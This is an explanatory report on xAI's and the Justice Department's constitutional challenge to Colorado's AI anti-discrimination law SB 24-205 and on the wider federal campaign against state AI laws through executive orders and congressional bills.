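# The xAI and Justice Department challenge to Colorado's AI law and the federal campaign against state AI laws

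## The Colorado law, the lawsuit and the legal terms

*xAI v. Weiser* is a lawsuit by Elon Musk's company xAI over Colorado's Senate Bill 24-205 (SB 24-205), a statute on discrimination by artificial intelligence (AI) systems. xAI filed it in the federal district court in Denver on 9 April 2026, less than three months before companies had to start complying with the statute. On 24 April the US Justice Department asked to join the case on xAI's side. Colorado did not object, and Chief Judge Daniel Domenico granted the request the same day. On 27 April Magistrate Judge Cyrus Chung suspended enforcement at the joint request of xAI, the department and Colorado. The docket in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *xAI v. Weiser* runs to mid-November 2026 and contains no ruling on whether the statute is constitutional. The department's intervention was the Trump administration's first litigation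 against state regulation of AI, according to Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk's xAI Seeks Injunction*. It came four months after a presidential order against state AI laws, Order 14365, which singled out Colorado's.

xAI is a Nevada company with headquarters in Palo Alto, California, and no offices in Colorado. In April 2026 it also owned the social network X, as KUNC's *Elon Musk's xAI sues Colorado over AI consumer protection law* (2026) reported. Its main product is Grok, a large language model: a system that learns patterns from very large amounts of text and writes text in reply to a user's prompt. Most people know Grok as a chatbot, but in xAI's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026) the company listed other uses. Recruiters can have Grok screen and summarise résumés, and mortgage brokers can speed up underwriting with it. Uses like these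 brought xAI within reach of the Colorado statute.

The defendant is Philip Weiser, Colorado's attorney general, who alone had the power to enforce SB 24-205. He and Governor Jared Polis are both Democrats, and neither was happy with the statute. Polis signed it on 17 May 2024 while voicing "reservations", and within weeks he, Weiser and the bill's sponsor, Senator Robert Rodriguez, announced that they wanted to revise it. In August 2025 Weiser called it "really problematic". xAI quoted all these statements in its complaint. They concern cost, innovation and unintended consequences, and none is an admission that the statute was unconstitutional.

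### What SB 24-205 required

Legislators first set the law to take effect on 1 February 2026. In an August 2025 special session, they delayed it to 30 June 2026 through the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 25B-004* (2025), without changing its substance. Polis signed a narrower replacement, SB 26-189, on 14 May 2026, before any of the old duties had begun. Most of the replacement, including the repeal of the old text, starts only on 1 January 2027 under the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026). Read literally, this leaves a six-month gap between the old law's start date and its repeal. Ropes & Gray's *Colorado Scales Back AI Law with Targeted Implications for Health Care* (2026) nonetheless treats the 2024 act as never taking effect.

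The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024) defined algorithmic discrimination as any condition in which use of an AI system results in "an unlawful differential treatment or impact" that disfavours a person or group on a protected ground. The grounds were age, colour, disability, ethnicity, genetic information, limited proficiency in English, national origin, race, religion, reproductive health, sex, veteran status, and any other classification that state or federal law protects. The words "impact" and "unlawful" matter a good deal for the lawsuit. "Impact" covers unequal results that nobody intended. "Unlawful" seems to tie the definition to existing discrimination law, but the legislature did not say which body of law, or what test, decides when an impact is unlawful.

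A consequential decision was one with a material legal or similarly significant effect on whether a Colorado resident got something, or on its cost or terms, in one of eight fields: education, employment, financial services, essential government services, health care, housing, insurance or legal services. A high-risk system was any AI system that made such a decision or was a "substantial factor" in making it. That threshold was low, since an output only had to assist in the decision and be capable of altering the outcome. A ranking that a recruiter consulted before choosing whom to interview would very probably have counted as a substantial factor.

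The law exempted tools for narrow procedural tasks and a list of everyday software, including spreadsheets, spell-checkers, spam filters, and chatbots that answer questions under a policy against discriminatory or harmful content. Software on the list lost its exemption once it became a substantial factor in a consequential decision, so Grok's status depended on how people used it. It might have been exempt as a general chatbot, but not when used to screen résumés. xAI itself pleaded that Grok is a high-risk system, and it had good reason to, because a company can challenge a law in advance only if the law plausibly applies to it.

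The law's definition of algorithmic discrimination excluded the offer, licence or use of a high-risk system "for the sole purpose of" a company's self-testing for discrimination. It also excluded the same activities when their sole purpose was "expanding an applicant, customer, or participant pool to increase diversity or redress historical discrimination". Both xAI and the Justice Department attack this second exclusion, the diversity exception.

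The exception's wording is narrower than its opponents' summaries. xAI's complaint describes it as promoting discrimination "intended to" increase diversity or redress past wrongs. The Justice Department, announcing its intervention, called it a carve-out for discriminatory algorithms that advance diversity. Both descriptions omit the sole-purpose limit and the reference to a pool. An employer that uses AI to find and invite people who would not otherwise have applied is expanding a pool, but on the natural reading, one that uses AI to choose among existing applicants is not. The exception is therefore much narrower than a general licence to discriminate. The constitutional objection still remains, because a company can widen a pool by treating people differently according to race, for example when deciding who sees a job advertisement.

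The statute put duties on developers, which build AI systems or intentionally and substantially modify them, and deployers, which use high-risk systems. Both had to use reasonable care to protect consumers from known or reasonably foreseeable risks of algorithmic discrimination, though developers were responsible only for risks from the intended and contracted uses of their products. A company that followed the statute's detailed rules gained a rebuttable presumption that it had used reasonable care, which a court would accept unless the attorney general proved otherwise. As written, the statute required companies to take care but did not require them to guarantee equal results. The Justice Department's case depends on the argument that the duty of care largely amounts to such a guarantee in practice.

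For developers the detailed rules were mostly about disclosure. They had to give deployers:

- summaries of the training data
- the system's known limitations and its risks of discrimination
- an account of how they had evaluated it
- instructions on how to use and monitor it

They also had to publish a statement on their high-risk systems and on how they managed the risks. They could withhold trade secrets.

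Deployers had the heavier administrative duties. Each needed a risk management programme that was reasonable in light of a recognised standard, such as the AI framework of the federal National Institute of Standards and Technology. Each also had to complete an impact assessment every year, and another within 90 days of any substantial modification. The assessment covered the system's purpose, data, performance and discrimination risks, and the steps taken against those risks. A deployer with fewer than fifty full-time employees could skip the programme, the assessment and a required website statement if it did not train the system on its own data and met some further conditions. It still had to use reasonable care and notify the people affected.

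The law also treated banks and insurers under comparable supervision as compliant. Under another clause, the statute imposed no obligation that adversely affected anyone's freedom of speech. That clause does little to resolve xAI's free-speech claims, because a court would still have to decide which obligations have that effect.

Only the attorney general could enforce the law. A violation was an unfair trade practice under the state's consumer protection law, which sets penalties of up to $20,000 per violation, or up to $50,000 if the victim is elderly. In 2019, legislators raised those limits from $2,000 and $10,000, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Consumer Protection Act*. A company had a defence if it had found and fixed the violation through user feedback, adversarial testing or internal review, and otherwise complied with a recognised risk framework.

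### One job applicant under the statute

Suppose a 58-year-old woman in Pueblo applies for an accounting job at a company with 300 employees, and the company ranks résumés with a tool licensed from a software firm. The software firm is the developer, the company is the deployer, and the applicant is the consumer, a term that covered every Colorado resident.

The two businesses would have had to do much of what the law required before the applicant sent anything. The software firm would have given the company its documentation, including what it knew about the tool's tendency to disfavour any group, and the company would have used it to write its impact assessment.

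Before deciding, the company would have had to tell the applicant that an AI system would be a substantial factor in the decision. The notice had to describe the system in plain language, explain its purpose and give the company's contact details. It also had to mention any right the applicant had under Colorado's privacy law to opt out of profiling.

If the company had rejected the applicant, it would have had to state the principal reasons, including how and to what degree the tool contributed, what type of data the tool processed and where the data came from. If the tool had misread the résumé and recorded a two-year employment gap that never existed, the applicant could have corrected the record. The applicant could also have appealed, and a human would have had to review the decision if that was technically feasible.

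Suppose the company discovers months later that the tool has been unlawfully discriminating against applicants over fifty. It would have had at most 90 days to notify Weiser. Once it gave the software firm a credible report, that firm would have had up to 90 days to inform Weiser and every other known customer. SB 24-205 did not require either business to tell the applicant, and the applicant could not have sued under it. The applicant could still have brought any claim available under ordinary age discrimination law, because the legislature left existing remedies in place.

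Much of what the applicant stood to gain was procedural: a warning, reasons, a chance to correct the data and an appeal. Barnes & Thornburg's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado's 'Algorithmic Discrimination' Law* (2026) describes the Justice Department's two counts. The department alleged that the statute compels discrimination by holding companies responsible for unequal results, and that its diversity exception authorises discrimination. Neither count concerns telling applicants why a company rejected them, but the department asked the court to block the whole statute, which would have removed the notices too.

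### Disparate impact in numbers

Disparate impact is a neutral practice's unequal effect on a protected group, whether or not anyone intended it. Suppose 100 people from group A and 100 from group B apply for jobs, and a screening tool that never sees group membership selects 60 from A and 40 from B. The selection rates are 60% and 40%, and the ratio between them is

40% ÷ 60% ≈ 0.67.

In 1978, federal agencies adopted a rule of thumb for such cases, the four-fifths guideline. A selection rate below four-fifths of the most successful group's rate generally counts as evidence of adverse impact. Four-fifths of 60% is 48%, so group B's 40 selections are eight fewer than the guideline's threshold.

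The guideline is a crude screening device. If the tool selected both groups at the same underlying rate, a gap as wide as 60 against 40 would occur by chance only about once in 200 runs. With ten applicants in each group, a result of six against four gives the same ratio of 0.67 but is almost no evidence that the underlying rates differ. A low ratio also does not settle liability, because in federal employment law an employer can generally defend a practice with unequal effects by showing that it is related to the job and necessary for the business.

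SB 24-205 did not contain a four-fifths rule or any other numerical threshold. The attorney general could fill in details by regulation but had not completed that rulemaking when xAI sued. It is therefore uncertain whether 60 against 40 would have breached the statute.

The same figures show why the Justice Department's argument has force. Suppose there are exactly 100 places. Moving five of them from group A to group B gives 55 against 45, a ratio of 0.82, which clears the guideline, but five people from group A who would have been selected now miss out. PPC Land (2026), a trade publication on digital marketing, reports the department's argument that in hiring and admissions, where places are fixed, an algorithm can become more favourable to one group only by becoming less favourable to another. The arithmetic is correct, but the company could get from 60 to 55 in different ways. It could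 add points for membership of group B, which is plainly discrimination. Or it could drop a criterion, such as postcode, that correlates with group membership and predicts job performance badly, and then judge every applicant by the same standard. It is much harder to say whether the second change is also discrimination under the Constitution when the company makes it to narrow the gap.

### The constitutional and procedural terms

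*Equal protection* is the rule in the Fourteenth Amendment that no state may deny any person the equal protection of the laws. It binds governments, not private companies, so a private employer's biased software does not violate it. xAI and the Justice Department therefore have to argue that Colorado's statute required or authorized private businesses to discriminate.

*Strict scrutiny* is the test courts apply when a government classifies people by race. Courts uphold the classification only if it is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest, and few pass. Courts apply a somewhat easier test to classifications by sex and a much easier one to most others, including age. The grounds listed in SB 24-205 therefore fall under several standards of review.

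*Preemption* is when federal law displaces state law. It is central to the wider federal campaign against state AI rules, but neither xAI nor the Justice Department relied on it in this case. When they filed, Congress had passed no comprehensive AI statute that could have displaced Colorado's law.

*Intervention* means joining a lawsuit as a party with one's own claims. Outsiders often need a judge's permission, but under the Civil Rights Act of 1964 a judge must let the federal government into an equal protection case if it applies in time and the attorney general certifies that the case is of general public importance. Acting Attorney General Todd Blanche signed that certificate on 24 April, and Domenico's order is based on it. xAI had brought six claims, under the free speech, commerce, due process and equal protection provisions of the Constitution, but only equal protection gave the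 department this right to intervene. The lack of a separate free-speech count in the department's complaint is therefore weak evidence of what the department thought of xAI's other claims. PPC Land notes that the department's complaint also described the statute as a restraint on speech.

A *preliminary injunction* is a court order that blocks enforcement while a case is decided. To get one, a plaintiff normally has to show that it is likely to win and that it will suffer irreparable harm without the order. The court also weighs the hardship to each side and the public interest. xAI had not yet asked for one when Chung suspended enforcement on 27 April. Chung based the suspension on the parties' agreement and made no finding about xAI's chances of winning.

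## The federal orders and plans against state AI laws

Before xAI sued, President Donald Trump had signed three executive orders that bear on the Colorado case. An executive order is a written instruction to federal departments. It can direct how officials use the powers Congress has given them, but it cannot repeal a statute or require a state to do anything. Only the last order, Order 14365, is about state AI laws. The earliest does not mention AI, but it comes closest to describing the claim the Justice Department later brought.

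### The retreat from disparate impact

Trump signed Order 14281 on 23 April 2025, a year and a day before the Justice Department asked to join xAI's lawsuit. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Restoring Equality of Opportunity and Meritocracy* (2025), made it federal policy to eliminate disparate-impact liability "in all contexts to the maximum degree possible". Trump argued that a business facing liability for unequal results will protect itself by racially balancing its workforce, and that a rule against discrimination therefore ends up requiring discrimination. He overstated the law when he wrote of a "near insurmountable presumption" of discrimination where outcomes differ, ignoring employers' business-necessity defence.

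Agencies had to give low priority to enforcing every statute and regulation that includes disparate-impact liability, among them the employment title of the Civil Rights Act. The attorney general and the chair of the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces that title, had 45 days to review their pending cases. The title itself did not change. Congress wrote disparate impact into it in 1991, and a rejected applicant can still sue a private employer on that basis even if the government does not pursue such cases.

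Two clauses concern the states. Trump gave the attorney general 30 days to report on laws, "including at the State level", that impose disparate-impact liability, and on measures to address any legal defects in them. He also directed the attorney general to determine whether federal law preempts such state laws or whether they have "constitutional infirmities that warrant Federal action", and to take appropriate measures. SB 24-205 is arguably such a law, and the department eventually challenged it on constitutional grounds. So more than seven months before Trump issued an instruction about AI, the department already had one that suited the Colorado case.

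On 10 December 2025, the Department of Justice (2025) changed its rules implementing Title VI of the Civil Rights Act, which forbids discrimination by race, colour or national origin in programmes that receive federal money. Since 1966 the rules had also barred recipients from using criteria with a discriminatory effect. The department deleted that provision, removed the words "or effect" from the provision on where recipients site their facilities, and cut passages on affirmative action and employment practices. The changes took effect the same day. The department skipped the usual public comment by relying on an exception for rules about grants and contracts.

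The department argues that disparate-impact liability gives organisations a reason to treat people differently by race, which it says equal protection forbids. An organisation may not know that its results are unequal until it investigates, so the risk of liability pushes it to sort people by race and count them. If it finds a gap, it has a reason to close it, and could do so by treating the groups differently. The department called this a "serious constitutional concern", which is more cautious than Trump's statement in Order 14281 that disparate-impact liability violates the Constitution.

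The department also concluded that its Title VI regulations went further than Congress allowed, because the Supreme Court had read the statute in *Alexander v. Sandoval* (2001) as prohibiting only intentional discrimination. This argument does not work against Colorado, because a state legislature does not need authority under Title VI to pass a law.

The change probably had little practical effect. The department said its enforcement of the deleted provisions had been "minimal and sporadic" since 2001. It made about 21,600 awards worth $19.6 billion over four years, and counted just over 100 active Title VI investigations and compliance reviews for fiscal years 2020 to 2024. It did not track how many of those rested on disparate impact alone. The new rule freed recipients of the department's money from a federal duty but did not stop states from imposing a similar one under their own laws.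 Statistics showing unequal results can also still help prove intentional discrimination.

### Order 14319 and the AI that agencies buy

Trump signed Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (Federal Register, 2025), on 23 July 2025. It allows heads of federal agencies to buy only large language models whose developers followed two principles.

The first, truth-seeking, requires a model to be truthful when a user asks for facts or analysis. It must also prioritize historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity, and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory.

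Ideological neutrality, the other principle, requires "neutral, nonpartisan tools" that do not manipulate their answers in favour of dogmas "such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). Developers may not intentionally build partisan or ideological judgments into a model's outputs unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. That exception could be wide, because Trump told the officials writing the guidance to let vendors show transparency by disclosing documents such as the system prompt, a developer's standing instructions to a model. A vendor with an openly slanted model might argue that disclosure is enough, although the requirement for neutral tools suggests it is not.

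Trump gave three examples of the problem. One model had changed the race or sex of historical figures, including popes and Vikings, when users asked for pictures. Another refused to make images celebrating the achievements of white people but did so for other races. A third asserted that nobody should "misgender" a person even to prevent a nuclear apocalypse. All three examples concern what a chatbot or image generator shows its users, whereas SB 24-205 mainly covered software that ranks job applicants or decides who gets a mortgage.

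Each new federal contract for a language model must require compliance with the principles. A vendor that loses its contract for breaking them and not fixing the problem in a reasonable time must pay to take the system out of service. Agencies were to add the same terms to existing contracts where practicable.

The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees federal spending and procurement, had until 20 November 2025 to write the guidance. It issued Memorandum M-26-04, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), three weeks late, on 11 December. OMB told agencies to obtain a basic set of materials from each vendor: an acceptable-use policy, a summary of the model and its limitations, guidance for users, and a way for users to report outputs that violate the principles. Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to update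 their procedures. The list looks much like what SB 24-205 required developers to give deployers, but a vendor can avoid the federal requirement by not selling to the government.

Order 14319 places no obligations on states or on companies that sell only to private customers. In it, Trump wrote that the federal government should be "hesitant to regulate the functionality of AI models" on the private market. But the order supplied terms for the later dispute. It defines DEI in AI to include distorting facts about race or sex, and it treats DEI and truth as competing goals. In December Trump applied the same contrast to Colorado's statute, where it fits less well. A picture of a Viking can be historically false, but a résumé score is a prediction of how someone will do in a job, and it is much less clear what would make a fairer score untruthful.

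### The Senate vote and the AI Action Plan

Republicans in Congress had meanwhile tried to stop state AI laws by statute. The House put a ten-year moratorium on enforcing them into its 2025 budget bill, and the Senate's version made the moratorium a condition of receiving federal broadband money. On 1 July 2025 senators voted 99 to 1 to remove the provision. That margin overstates their opposition to limiting state AI laws, because a compromise between Ted Cruz, the moratorium's main advocate, and Marsha Blackburn, a Republican critic, had just collapsed, and Cruz himself voted for removal once it was clear the provision would fail.

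Three weeks later, on the same day as Order 14319, the White House published *America's AI Action Plan* (2025). It recommended that agencies with discretionary AI funding consider a state's regulatory climate when awarding money, and limit the award if the state's rules might make the funding less effective. The plan also said it was not meant to interfere with "prudent" state laws that did not unduly restrict innovation. It did not define a burdensome law, name any states or say how much money was at risk.

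The plan also called for the National Institute of Standards and Technology to remove references to DEI from its AI risk framework. Colorado's SB 24-205 used that framework as a benchmark, so a federal revision could have changed what counted as good practice in the state without anyone challenging the law.

The plan was a set of recommendations and was not binding. Its funding threat also had a legal weakness that Order 14365 later shared. Congress sets the conditions on federal grants, and an agency can add its own only where a statute allows it. The Senate had just removed a similar condition.

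### Order 14365, task by task

Quinlan (2025) reported in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* that by November 2025 Republican lawmakers were again circulating language to block enforcement of state AI laws. Congressional leaders left the language out of that year's defence bill, and on 11 December Trump signed Executive Order 14365.

He made three complaints in the Federal Register's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025): that fifty sets of rules are hard to comply with, especially for start-ups; that state laws increasingly require companies to embed "ideological bias" in their models; and that some states regulate beyond their borders. The only state law he described was Colorado's. He warned that companies might have to make their models give false answers so that no protected group would face a "differential treatment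 or impact". The quotation omits the word "unlawful", which comes just before it in the statute. Without that word, the definition seems to cover any unequal result.

Trump then gave his officials a series of tasks, most with deadlines. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (29 November 2026) reviews the main federal moves since then and is useful for checking what became of those tasks.

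| Task | Who | Due | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Create the AI Litigation Task Force | Attorney general | 10 January 2026 | Attorney General Pam Bondi created it on 9 January |
| Publish a list of "onerous" state AI laws | Commerce Department | 11 March 2026 | Absent from Broadband Breakfast's review |
| Issue a notice tying some broadband money to that list | Commerce Department | 11 March 2026 | No notice or loss of money in the same review |
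| Explain when federal law on deception preempts state AI laws | Federal Trade Commission (FTC) | 11 March 2026 | Proposal only, on 1 July |
| Start a proceeding on a federal disclosure standard | Federal Communications Commission (FCC) | 90 days after the Commerce list | No proceeding in the same review |
| Recommend legislation | Two White House advisers | None | Framework of 20 March 2026 |

The task force's "sole responsibility" is to challenge state AI laws that conflict with the order's policy of a "minimally burdensome national policy framework for AI". A court can strike down a state law only if it violates the Constitution or federal law, so conflict with that policy is not enough. Trump suggested two legal grounds, interstate commerce and preemption by existing federal regulations, and added a general category of laws "otherwise unlawful" in the attorney general's judgment. When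 the department intervened in Denver, it used neither ground. It brought an equal protection claim, which falls under the general category and follows the reasoning of Order 14281 and the December rule change much more closely than anything specific in Order 14365.

The plan depended on Commerce's list, which had to include, at a minimum, laws that require AI models "to alter their truthful outputs" and laws that may compel companies to disclose information in breach of the First Amendment. SB 24-205 was an obvious candidate, given Trump's description of it and its many disclosure duties. The consequences of being listed would have included possible referral to the task force, the start of the FCC's 90-day clock and the loss of broadband money, but listing would not have invalidated any law.

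That money comes from the Broadband Equity Access and Deployment programme, a $42.45 billion fund that Congress created in 2021 to extend fast internet service. The threat covers only "non-deployment" funds, roughly what remains after a state has paid to build its networks. Trump ordered Commerce to write a notice making states with onerous laws ineligible for these funds "to the maximum extent allowed by Federal law". Broadband Breakfast slightly overstates this by describing the order itself as having made those states ineligible. The notice was to apply to states on Commerce's list, so without a list it would exclude no state. A short news article that mentions no withheld money is weak evidence that no state has lost any, but the design of the order also suggests that none has.

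A second funding clause, which has drawn less attention but could reach further, required every agency to review its discretionary grants and determine whether it could withhold them from states with conflicting AI laws. A state that had already passed such a law could stay eligible by signing a binding agreement not to enforce it during the grant period. The clause covers laws the task force has challenged as well as those on Commerce's list, so a state could have to choose between a grant and its statute as soon as the department sued, before any judge had considered the case. Whether agencies have the statutory power to impose such terms would depend on the grant programme.

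The FTC, which polices deceptive business practices, missed its deadline by sixteen weeks. On 1 July 2026 its commissioners voted 2 to 0 to seek comment on a proposed statement under which federal law would displace a law like Colorado's where the two conflict. The FCC's chairman only had to open a proceeding on whether to adopt a disclosure standard that would preempt conflicting state laws.

In the order, Trump also told his advisers that their proposal for legislation should not preempt otherwise lawful state laws on child safety, on data centres and computing infrastructure (with an exception for general permitting reforms), or on a state's own purchase and use of AI. He left room to add other topics but did not list civil rights. These exemptions apply only to the proposal, so they do not stop the task force from suing over a child-safety law or Commerce from listing one.

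The order thus binds only federal officials, and only as far as existing law permits. Alan Butler, who runs the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, wrote within days that the president has no authority to "eliminate" state laws or ban state regulation of AI, according to Broadband Breakfast. He is right that an executive order cannot do either on its own, but a court might still strike down a particular law if the task force sues. Such lawsuits are the only tool in the order that could lead to a binding judgment against a state.

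### Congress in 2026

Trump acknowledged in Order 14365 that he needed Congress. On 20 March 2026, the White House sent Congress a framework asking for a "minimally burdensome national standard". EPIC called it "light on protection and heavy on promotion of dangerous AI systems" the same day. Manatt's *Major Federal AI Developments Signal a Rapidly Shifting Regulatory Landscape* counts seven priorities in the framework, starting with protecting children. The framework has no legal effect because it consists of recommendations for a bill that others would have to write.

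Blackburn had already written text for a federal AI framework. MultiState's *White House Campaign Against State AI Legislation Gains Momentum in 2026* (2026) describes it as the first such text that Congress could consider, with provisions on consumer safety, children, platform liability and intellectual property. Manatt thought it unlikely to advance in that form.

A bipartisan group in the House got further. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act on 4 June. Two more Republicans and two more Democrats backed it. The supporters had different aims. In Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan release a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act* (2026), the Indiana Republican Erin Houchin warned that a patchwork of fifty state laws would leave America behind China, while Trahan talked about protecting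 workers and holding the most powerful systems to account.

The bipartisan draft would have preempted some state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). This was much less than the 2025 moratorium. DLA Piper's *US Federal* explains that the draft would not have applied after a system's deployment or displaced generally applicable state laws, though it might have displaced three state laws on developers of the most advanced models.

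A safety group told Roll Call that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. The co-chairs of a House commission on AI, including the Democrat Ted Lieu, said it "cannot serve as the basis for productive dialogue", according to Tech Policy Press' *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*. Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026) reports that the White House had been sceptical of any approach that put strict requirements on companies.

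On 23 July the same six members introduced the FRONTIER Act, a bill developed from the draft. Its preemption clause, in the U.S. House of Representatives' *The FRONTIER Act* (2026), would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations on artificial intelligence developers" concerning disclosure about catastrophic risks, outside audits of how developers handle those risks, and the reporting of safety incidents. The bill would create federal duties in the same areas, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day. State attorneys general who opt in could sue to collect them. The bill would therefore replace state rules with federal ones, whereas the moratorium would have blocked state rules without replacing most of them.

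The bill would also have had very little effect on SB 24-205. The three areas deal almost entirely with catastrophes, not with harms such as a hiring tool marking down applicants over fifty. The bill also expressly lets states regulate deployers and users through civil rights and consumer protection law. The accounting applicant in Pueblo would have kept her rights to notice, reasons and an appeal, because those were the employer's duties. The software firm's duties look safe too, though less clearly. The bill's exception for civil rights law covers rules on deployers only if those rules put no substantive obligations on developers, so the survival of the firm's duties would depend on discrimination falling outside the three areas. A court that read "safety incident" broadly might also find that the bill conflicts with the firm's duty to report discrimination to Weiser.

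The leading bill in Congress would thus mostly leave alone the law Trump chose as his example. For other states with laws on hiring or lending software, the task force is a greater threat than the bill, while the bill is the greater threat to states that regulate the makers of the most powerful models.

No preemption statute had passed by early December 2026. Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) found in mid-September that none of the eleven had reached the House floor. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) listed only that bill's introduction and its referral to two committees up to September. Any bill that has not passed when the current Congress ends in early January will lapse and have to be reintroduced.

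Democrats are set to control both chambers of Congress from January, according to Smith (2026) in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*. Smith expects the patchwork of state laws to survive the elections but sees a chance of a federal standard. On 19 November Trahan published a summary of the bill that calls for "floor preemption", which would keep state laws that are more protective than the federal standard and override weaker ones. This is nearly the reverse of Order 14365, in which Trump asked for a framework that forbids state laws conflicting with a policy of minimal burden. Broadband Breakfast raises the practical difficulty of who would decide whether a state law is more protective.

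Trump can veto whatever Congress passes. In early November he said "I don't mind guardrails", provided they did not leave the United States far behind China, as Reuters reported in *Trump says AI risks can be managed* (2026). On 19 November he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", according to Bloomberg's *Trump warns against robust regulations* (2026). These remarks leave room for him to sign a federal law that requires little of companies, but he seems less likely to sign one that lets California or Colorado require more. Unless one side compromises, executive action will probably remain the main federal pressure on state AI laws in 2027.

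### From the orders to the Colorado case

The documents are good evidence of intent. Trump named Colorado's law as a problem in December 2025 and told the attorney general to challenge laws of that kind, and the Justice Department did so 134 days later. The documents are also good evidence of coordination, at least over AI. Few departments get this much guidance from the White House in choosing their constitutional litigation. The president's special adviser for AI and cryptocurrency has a role in every operative section of the order, from consulting on which laws to challenge to preparing the legislation.

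The link to the civil rights orders rests more on inference. Order 14365 does not cite Order 14281 or Order 14319, although its argument about truth comes from the latter. The department changed its Title VI rules the day before Trump signed Order 14365, but nothing in the two texts connects them. The department also insisted more than once in the rule that it would have acted without instruction from the president. Lawyers write such statements to protect a rule in court, so they are weak evidence of the department's motives. They are still consistent with a civil rights division that had its own objection to disparate impact and would have disliked SB 24-205 even if the law had not concerned AI.

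The timing of the lawsuit also suggests some opportunism. The task force had existed since January, and the department could have sued Colorado itself, but it waited until xAI had filed and then joined within fifteen days. The orders don't explain why it waited. They do show that the administration was already publicly hostile to the law four months before xAI's complaint, so the complaint cannot have caused that hostility, though companies may have lobbied for the orders.

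MultiState counts direct political pressure on Republican allies, in states such as Florida and Utah, as one of the administration's three main tactics, along with preemption and Order 14365. If a legislator drops a bill after a call from Washington, no record of it appears in the Federal Register, so the official documents probably understate the campaign's reach.

The federal orders are even weaker in their practical effect. Six months after Order 14365, states were regulating AI more than before, according to ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026). Colorado did narrow its law, but Polis and Weiser had wanted to revise it since June 2024, ten months before the first of these orders.

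## xAI's claims on free speech, interstate commerce and vagueness

The Justice Department limited its case to equal protection. xAI had sued on much broader grounds fifteen days earlier, in a 75-page complaint with six claims.

| Claim | Constitutional basis | Argument |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Free speech | First Amendment | The duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination changes what Grok expresses and favours one viewpoint |
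| 2. Compelled disclosure | First Amendment | The required documents and reports force a developer to speak |
| 3. Regulation beyond the state's borders | Commerce Clause and the equal sovereignty of the states | Colorado regulates dealings that take place entirely elsewhere |
| 4. Undue burden | Commerce Clause | The cost to interstate trade clearly exceeds the benefit to Colorado |
| 5. Vagueness | Due Process Clause of the Fourteenth Amendment | Companies cannot tell what the statute requires |
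| 6. Equal protection | Equal Protection Clause of the Fourteenth Amendment | The diversity exception rewards discrimination |

The First Amendment mentions only Congress, but courts apply it to the states through the Fourteenth Amendment. The sixth claim largely overlaps with the Justice Department's case. xAI asked for a narrower order than the department did, one that would stop Weiser from enforcing the statute against xAI but not against others.

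The complaint contains only xAI's allegations, supported by facts and precedents that xAI chose, so it is good evidence of what xAI wanted but weak evidence of how SB 24-205 would have worked. No court has tested the claims. HR Dive reported that, under the order suspending enforcement, xAI would file a motion for a preliminary injunction or an amended complaint within 28 days of Colorado adopting either regulations or a new law. The complaint quotes Order 14365 in three places, once as proof that the law burdens commerce. This shows that xAI used the federal campaign, but not that xAI and the administration planned the case together.

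### Whether Grok was a high-risk system

A company that sues before anyone has enforced a law against it must show standing, meaning a real stake in the outcome. Under *Susan B. Anthony List v. Driehaus* (2014), it can do so if the law arguably covers its conduct and the threat of enforcement is credible. xAI alleges that it does business in Colorado, that Grok is a high-risk system and that Weiser has not ruled out enforcing the law against the company.

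The claim about Grok is the least certain of these. Business Law Today's *Colorado Enacts Law Regulating High-Risk Artificial Intelligence Systems* describes chatbots with a policy against discriminatory or harmful content as outside the definition. But this exemption did not cover consequential decisions, so whether Grok falls within the definition depends on what customers do with it and what xAI allows. If the exemption had covered those decisions too, xAI might have had no case against most of the statute.

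xAI's terms for consumers forbid "high-stakes automated decisions" about people's credit, education, jobs, housing, insurance or medical care. Its terms for businesses contain no such express ban. This difference matters because the enacted text of SB 24-205, the Colorado General Assembly's *An Act Concerning Consumer Protections in Interactions with Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2024), limited a developer's duty of care to a system's "intended and contracted uses". If a recruiter broke the consumer terms by pasting résumés into the Grok app, xAI would have had a good argument that it owed no duty of care for that use.

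xAI alleges that customers in health care and legal services use its business products to help make important decisions, and that financial firms use them to decide who gets a refund. It doesn't name any of these customers or describe a specific decision about a Colorado resident. xAI also cites its contracts with federal agencies, but these add little because SB 24-205 excluded systems acquired for the federal government unless they were a substantial factor in decisions about employment or housing.

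"Arguably" is a low threshold, and xAI probably meets it for the business products. But relying on those products for standing makes its free-speech claim harder to support, because most of its evidence that Grok is expressive comes from the public chatbot.

### Whether building a model is speech

The free-speech argument starts with how engineers make a language model. They choose the text it learns from, then fine-tune it by training it further on sample answers or on people's rankings of its answers. They also write its system prompt, or standing instructions.

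xAI illustrates this with basketball. Suppose a model links the Denver player Nikola Jokić to the sport with a weight of 0.6 and Oklahoma City's Shai Gilgeous-Alexander with a weight of 0.3, and therefore names Jokić as the best player. A developer who dislikes the Denver team could train the model on selected data until the second weight reached 0.9, and the model would then name Gilgeous-Alexander. Real models do not keep their answers in single numbers like this, and xAI calls the example simplified, but it is right that developers' choices affect what a model writes.

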